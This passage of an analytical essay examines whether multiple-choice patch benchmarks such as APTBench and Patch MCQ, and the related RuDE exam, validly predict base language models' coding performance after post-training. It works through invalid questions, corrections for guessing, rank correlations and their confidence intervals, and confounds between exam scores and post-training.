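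It could still hide some skill. If v is a model's score on the valid questions and w its score on the invalid ones, its total score is

0.575 · v + 0.425 · w

For the average total of 26.0%, v is 27% if models get a quarter of the invalid questions right by luck, and 45% if they get none right. Getting none right would require models to avoid the marked answer every time. That could happen on questions where the marked answer is plainly wrong and a distractor is right, but it seems unlikely across all 450 invalid questions.

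The same reasoning limits how much the faulty questions could have inflated Kimi K2's score on Fix Patch. If its 153 correct answers include all 63 invalid questions, it got 90 of the 169 valid ones right, or 53%. If they include none, it got 153 right, or 91%. Both scores are far above chance, although Kimi K2 may have memorized some of the fixes.

### Other explanations for low scores

Kimi K2 scored 66% on Fix Patch and 28% on Test Patch. Both sets come from SWE-bench Lite and use the same style of prompt, with three solved examples. A general inability to read code or answer with a letter would have lowered both scores, so much of the gap must come from something about the test patches themselves.

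One possible explanation is that a model isn't given all the information that determines whether a test works. A test may fail because of a wrong path or a missing package, and neither the issue nor the answer options show this.

Prompt length may also affect scores. The questions about locating bugs and choosing patches run from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. When a prompt is too long for a model, Qin and colleagues cut text from its beginning and end. If that description is literal, the cuts could remove the unfinished line that asks for a letter, and perhaps some of the options.

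A score can badly misrepresent a model. In another part of APTBench, models write an agent's next command from prompts of 32,000 tokens or more. GLM-4.5 scored 0.00% on this task, while GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model in the same family, scored 26.97%. The larger model probably had a problem with the format or length of the prompt, since it did better than the smaller one on most of the other software tasks.

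A preference for certain answer letters may also have lowered the models' scores by a few points. Rotating the options raised the average Patch MCQ score by 3.9 points on one question set, but adding that much to the Test Patch scores would leave most of them close to 30%.

Each explanation predicts something different, so a few extra runs could tell them apart:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
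|---|---|---|
| Invalid questions | Score only the questions that passed the audit | Scores rise well above 25% |
| Facts that appear only when the code runs | Drop distractors that crashed on both versions of the code | Scores rise on the remaining questions |
| Long prompts | Use one solved example instead of three | Scores rise, mostly on the longest questions |
| Letter preference | Rotate the options | Scores rise for models that favor one letter |
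| Weak base models | Give the same questions to strong post-trained models | Post-trained models do well |

Neither team reports a human baseline, which would be the most useful addition. One group of programmers could answer a sample of valid questions using only what the models receive, while a second group could also open the repository and run the code. If the first group scored 80%, the questions would be answerable from that material, and the models' low scores would reflect a lack of skill. If the first group scored 30% and the second scored 90%, the questions would lack necessary information. With 150 questions per group, each score would have a margin of error of at most 8 points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

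### Patch MCQ scores

Scores on the NVIDIA team's newer exam are higher. This table shows each base model's results when it reasons first and answers under all four rotations, with the score of its post-trained version on SWE-bench Verified:

| Base model | DeepSWE questions | SWE-bench Verified questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.2% | 55.3% | 79.0% |
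| Hy3-Preview | 50.8% | 58.3% | 78.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40.5% | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 46.1% | 55.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 38.8% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-Super | 41.2% | 49.8% | 60.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.6% | 43.2% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 34.8% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 28.7% | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Mean | 41.1% | 50.4% | 65.8% |

The guessing range is about 22% to 28% for both sets, or a little wider because some questions share an issue. Only Nemotron-Nano's DeepSWE score is close to that range.

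A score of 50% sounds better than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. If its score is s, then

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

The average model would then know the answer to 21% of the DeepSWE questions, 34% of the SWE-bench Verified questions and about 1% of the Test Patch questions. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models probably also have partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out one option.

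The higher scores don't show that base models improved between 2025 and 2026, since both the questions and most of the models changed. Only two models were tested on both benchmarks. GLM-4.5-Air scored 32.3% on Fix Patch and higher on both Patch MCQ sets. Kimi K2 scored 66.0% on Fix Patch and lower on both Patch MCQ sets, even though the audit found many invalid Fix Patch questions. Memorization could explain the drop, because the correct answers in Fix Patch are public patches. Harder distractors or the long record that a model has to read in Patch MCQ could also explain it.

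In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues tested the ten models without offering them options. They gave each model the agent's record up to the decisive step and let it continue for up to three steps. With 32 attempts at each task, the average model fixed the bug at least once in 64.8% of 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 22.4% of 120 DeepSWE tasks. These models can evidently write working fixes when an agent has done the early work, but succeeding once in 32 attempts is much less demanding than reliably recognising the right fix.

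### Measuring prediction

Yu and colleagues measure prediction with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. They rank the ten base models by exam score, rank them again by their post-trained scores, and compare the two lists. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. When no models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

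Hy3-Preview ranks first on the DeepSWE questions but third after post-training, so its rank difference d is 2, which adds 4 to the sum of squared differences. The sum for all ten models is 22, so the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 132/990, or 0.867. A company using these scores to choose between two of the ten models would pick the one that is weaker after post-training in 6 of the 45 possible pairs.

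The NVIDIA team also ran APTBench on the same ten models, so the two benchmarks are directly comparable:

| Questions | ρ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| APTBench, Fix Patch | 0.830 | 0.40 to 0.96 |
| APTBench, Test Patch | 0.316 | −0.41 to 0.80 |
| Patch MCQ, DeepSWE | 0.867 | 0.51 to 0.97 |
| Patch MCQ, SWE-bench Verified | 0.903 | 0.62 to 0.98 |

Yu and colleagues give no intervals, but a standard approximation provides rough ones. It converts ρ to

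z = ½ · ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

then adds and subtracts 1.96 · √(1.06 / (n − 3)), which is 0.76 for ten models, and converts the results back.

The intervals are so wide that there is no good reason to think Patch MCQ predicts better than Fix Patch, even though Patch MCQ was built more carefully. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats the ten models as independent, but three are Nemotron models from NVIDIA and two are from DeepSeek.

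The Test Patch result (ρ = 0.316) is weak evidence of even a small relationship. Models may only be guessing on this exam, and if it ranked ten models at random, ρ would typically be about 0.33 above or below zero.

### Easy and hard comparisons

After post-training, the ten models' scores range from 38.8% to 80.6%, so an exam can correlate highly with them mostly by separating the best models from the worst. Among the six models with the highest post-trained scores, ρ falls to 0.60 on both Patch MCQ sets, and with so few models even that correlation could easily be due to chance.

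Developers often choose between similar checkpoints (saved versions of a model), such as two of the same size trained on different data. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* that performance across model sizes tracks measures such as how well a model predicts text, but that it is unclear how well these measures work at a fixed size. They built 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and tried to predict which of two would do better after fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tried patch questions on a set like this, though it would be a much better test of their practical value.

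The correlations also vary with the benchmark being predicted. The DeepSWE questions predict scores slightly better on SWE-bench Multilingual (0.927), which covers nine programming languages, and slightly less well on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (0.796), which tests command-line work.

Questions from SWE-bench Pro had a lower correlation, 0.61. Yu and colleagues label this as a correlation with SWE-bench Verified scores, but it may actually be a correlation with Terminal-Bench scores. In the same table, the Patch MCQ figures for the other two question sets match the Terminal-Bench correlations that Yu and colleagues report elsewhere.

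### Why prediction doesn't establish validity

An exam can predict a model's later success without measuring the skill that it is supposed to measure. The NVIDIA team's figures for APTBench contain some striking examples:

| APTBench questions | Invalid | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Fix Patch | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| Plan (choosing the next step in a fix) | 33.3% | 0.806 |
| Handle Error (fixing an installation problem) | 90.5% | 0.770 |
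| Web research, average of all tasks | Not audited | 0.903 |
| Web research, writing answers in Chinese | Not audited | 0.988 |

Handle Error predicts bug-fixing fairly well even though nine in ten of its questions are invalid, possibly because its wrong options are damaged versions of the marked answer. A capable model might notice which plan is undamaged and choose it, even when that plan doesn't solve the problem.

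The web-research questions involve no patches. The last row measures how many words a model's answers to Chinese research questions share with the reference answers, and it ranks the ten models almost perfectly. This word overlap doesn't measure the ability to judge Python patches. The ranking is probably so accurate because models with better training do better at many things, including web research and bug-fixing.

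APTBench's original results also suggest this. Across the 14 models that Qin and colleagues tested, the ranking on Fix Patch correlates at 0.71 with the ranking on web research, but at only 0.08 with the ranking on Test Patch. If Fix Patch and Test Patch both measured the ability to judge code, their rankings should correlate more strongly. The correlation is low partly because Test Patch scores are so close to chance, which is also a reason not to treat Test Patch as a measure of that ability.

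The clearest example is bits per byte, which Yu and colleagues use to measure how well each base model predicts the text of the correct action, without using any wrong answers. On DeepSWE, this measure ranks the models with a correlation of 0.964, higher than Patch MCQ's. Yet when they used bits per byte to pick the correct action out of four, the average model was right only 26.9% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

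Some tests of base models are poor predictors of post-trained scores. HumanEval and MBPP, two older tests in which models write short functions, have correlations of −0.394 and 0.091 with the post-trained scores. The ten models' MBPP scores all fall between 67.2% and 86.0%, which leaves little room to separate them. A good correlation shows that a test picks up differences that matter for bug-fixing, but not what those differences are.

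### Is a good ranking enough?

Yu and colleagues reasonably reply to these doubts that the right order is "all checkpoint selection needs". A company choosing which of several base models to post-train has little reason to care whether a benchmark measures code judgment or general quality, as long as it reliably ranks the models correctly.

This is a good defense of using the exam to choose among finished models, but a weaker one of using it to guide training, which is what Qin and colleagues designed APTBench for. Suppose a team adds thousands of multiple-choice patch questions to its training data and its model's Fix Patch score rises by 15 points. The model may have become better at fixing bugs, or it may have learned to spot machine-written patches. We can't tell which from past correlations, because none of the earlier models had this training.

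The reply also removes much of the reason to use failed patches. A company that only needs to rank models could use bits per byte, which needs no distractors and ranked the ten models slightly better on both DeepSWE and SWE-bench Verified. The main reason to collect and check failed patches is to find out whether a model can tell right code from wrong, which requires a valid answer key.

### Three models with the same fine-tuning

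Another weakness of the correlations is that each company post-trains its models differently. A company that makes good base models may also be good at post-training. A base model could then seem to have great potential when much of the final model's performance comes from post-training.

To reduce this problem, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models in exactly the same way, on the same data for 1,000 steps (16.8 billion tokens). They then tested all three on SWE-bench Verified with the same agent program:

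| Base model | Patch MCQ, SWE-bench Pro questions | After identical fine-tuning | Public post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano | 33.4% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron-Super | 34.4% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 36.2% | 61.2% | 69.2% |

All three columns put the models in the same order. This is encouraging, because the companies' different methods can't explain the fine-tuned scores.

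However, three models have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would be correct a sixth of the time. The Patch MCQ scores are also close. Nemotron-Super beat Nemotron-Nano by one point on the exam and by almost 25 points after fine-tuning. Even with 756 questions, each exam score would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

The result also depends on where the questions come from. The SWE-bench Verified questions rank the models in the correct order too, but the DeepSWE questions rank Nemotron-Super above Qwen, which lowers the correlation to 0.50. Yu and colleagues treat the experiment as a sign that the trend continues rather than as a precise estimate.

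A larger version would need perhaps 20 or 30 base models, including several of the same size, all fine-tuned identically. That would be expensive, but small models would be enough to show whether patch questions can distinguish models with similar performance.

### A similar exam outside coding

Researchers have also tried to predict a model's potential from its choices in areas other than code. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuDE, an exam in which a base model chooses the better of two answers. Its 28,683 pairs cover medicine, law and finance, creative writing, and following complicated instructions.

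Li and colleagues start with a list of requirements for each answer. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 checks it against the list and sends it back until it meets every requirement. Gemini then writes a second answer of similar length that breaks one to five chosen requirements and satisfies the rest. People who reviewed 100 of the pairs agreed with the labels in 92% of cases.

This method lets the builders control the errors, which they can't do with failed patches. They can make a question harder by breaking fewer requirements. On the instruction-following questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 93.1% with five broken requirements to 70.1% with one. The drawback is that the labels depend on a model's judgment, while patch benchmarks can label answers by running the code.

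RuDE scores correlate above 0.90 with the post-trained models' scores on related tests. These are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves rather than the ranks. Li and colleagues also trained three base models with reinforcement learning on the medical tasks. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, and Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as their RuDE scores had predicted. As in the NVIDIA team's experiment, three models are too few for much confidence.

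Some scores are surprisingly low for an exam with two options per question. On the law and finance questions, Gemma-3-4B chose the better answer in only 37.9% of 4,542 pairs. Random guessing would almost always score between 48.5% and 51.5% on this many pairs, so bad luck can't explain the result. The model may have preferred the worse answers, or it may often have failed to give a usable answer. In the second case, the score would partly measure the ability to follow the exam's format. That could make the score useful for predicting later performance even if it didn't reflect any skill at judging answers.

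### Running base models directly

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) avoids multiple choice. It adapts existing agent programs so that a base model can operate them by continuing text, and leaves the tasks largely unchanged. The study runs six open base models on SWE-bench Verified with this method, whereas five of the six that Yu and colleagues ran from start to finish resolved no tasks.

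Its main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 50%.

Direct runs cost more than multiple-choice questions, but they could provide the independent evidence that patch exams lack. A builder could have the same base models try to fix each issue and also pick the correct patch for it from a list. If models usually picked the right patch for issues they could fix, and did worse on the others even after adjusting for each issue's difficulty, the exam would be measuring something specific to understanding the bug. If their picks were unrelated to which issues they could fix, the exam's correlation with post-trained scores would more likely come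 from the models' general quality.
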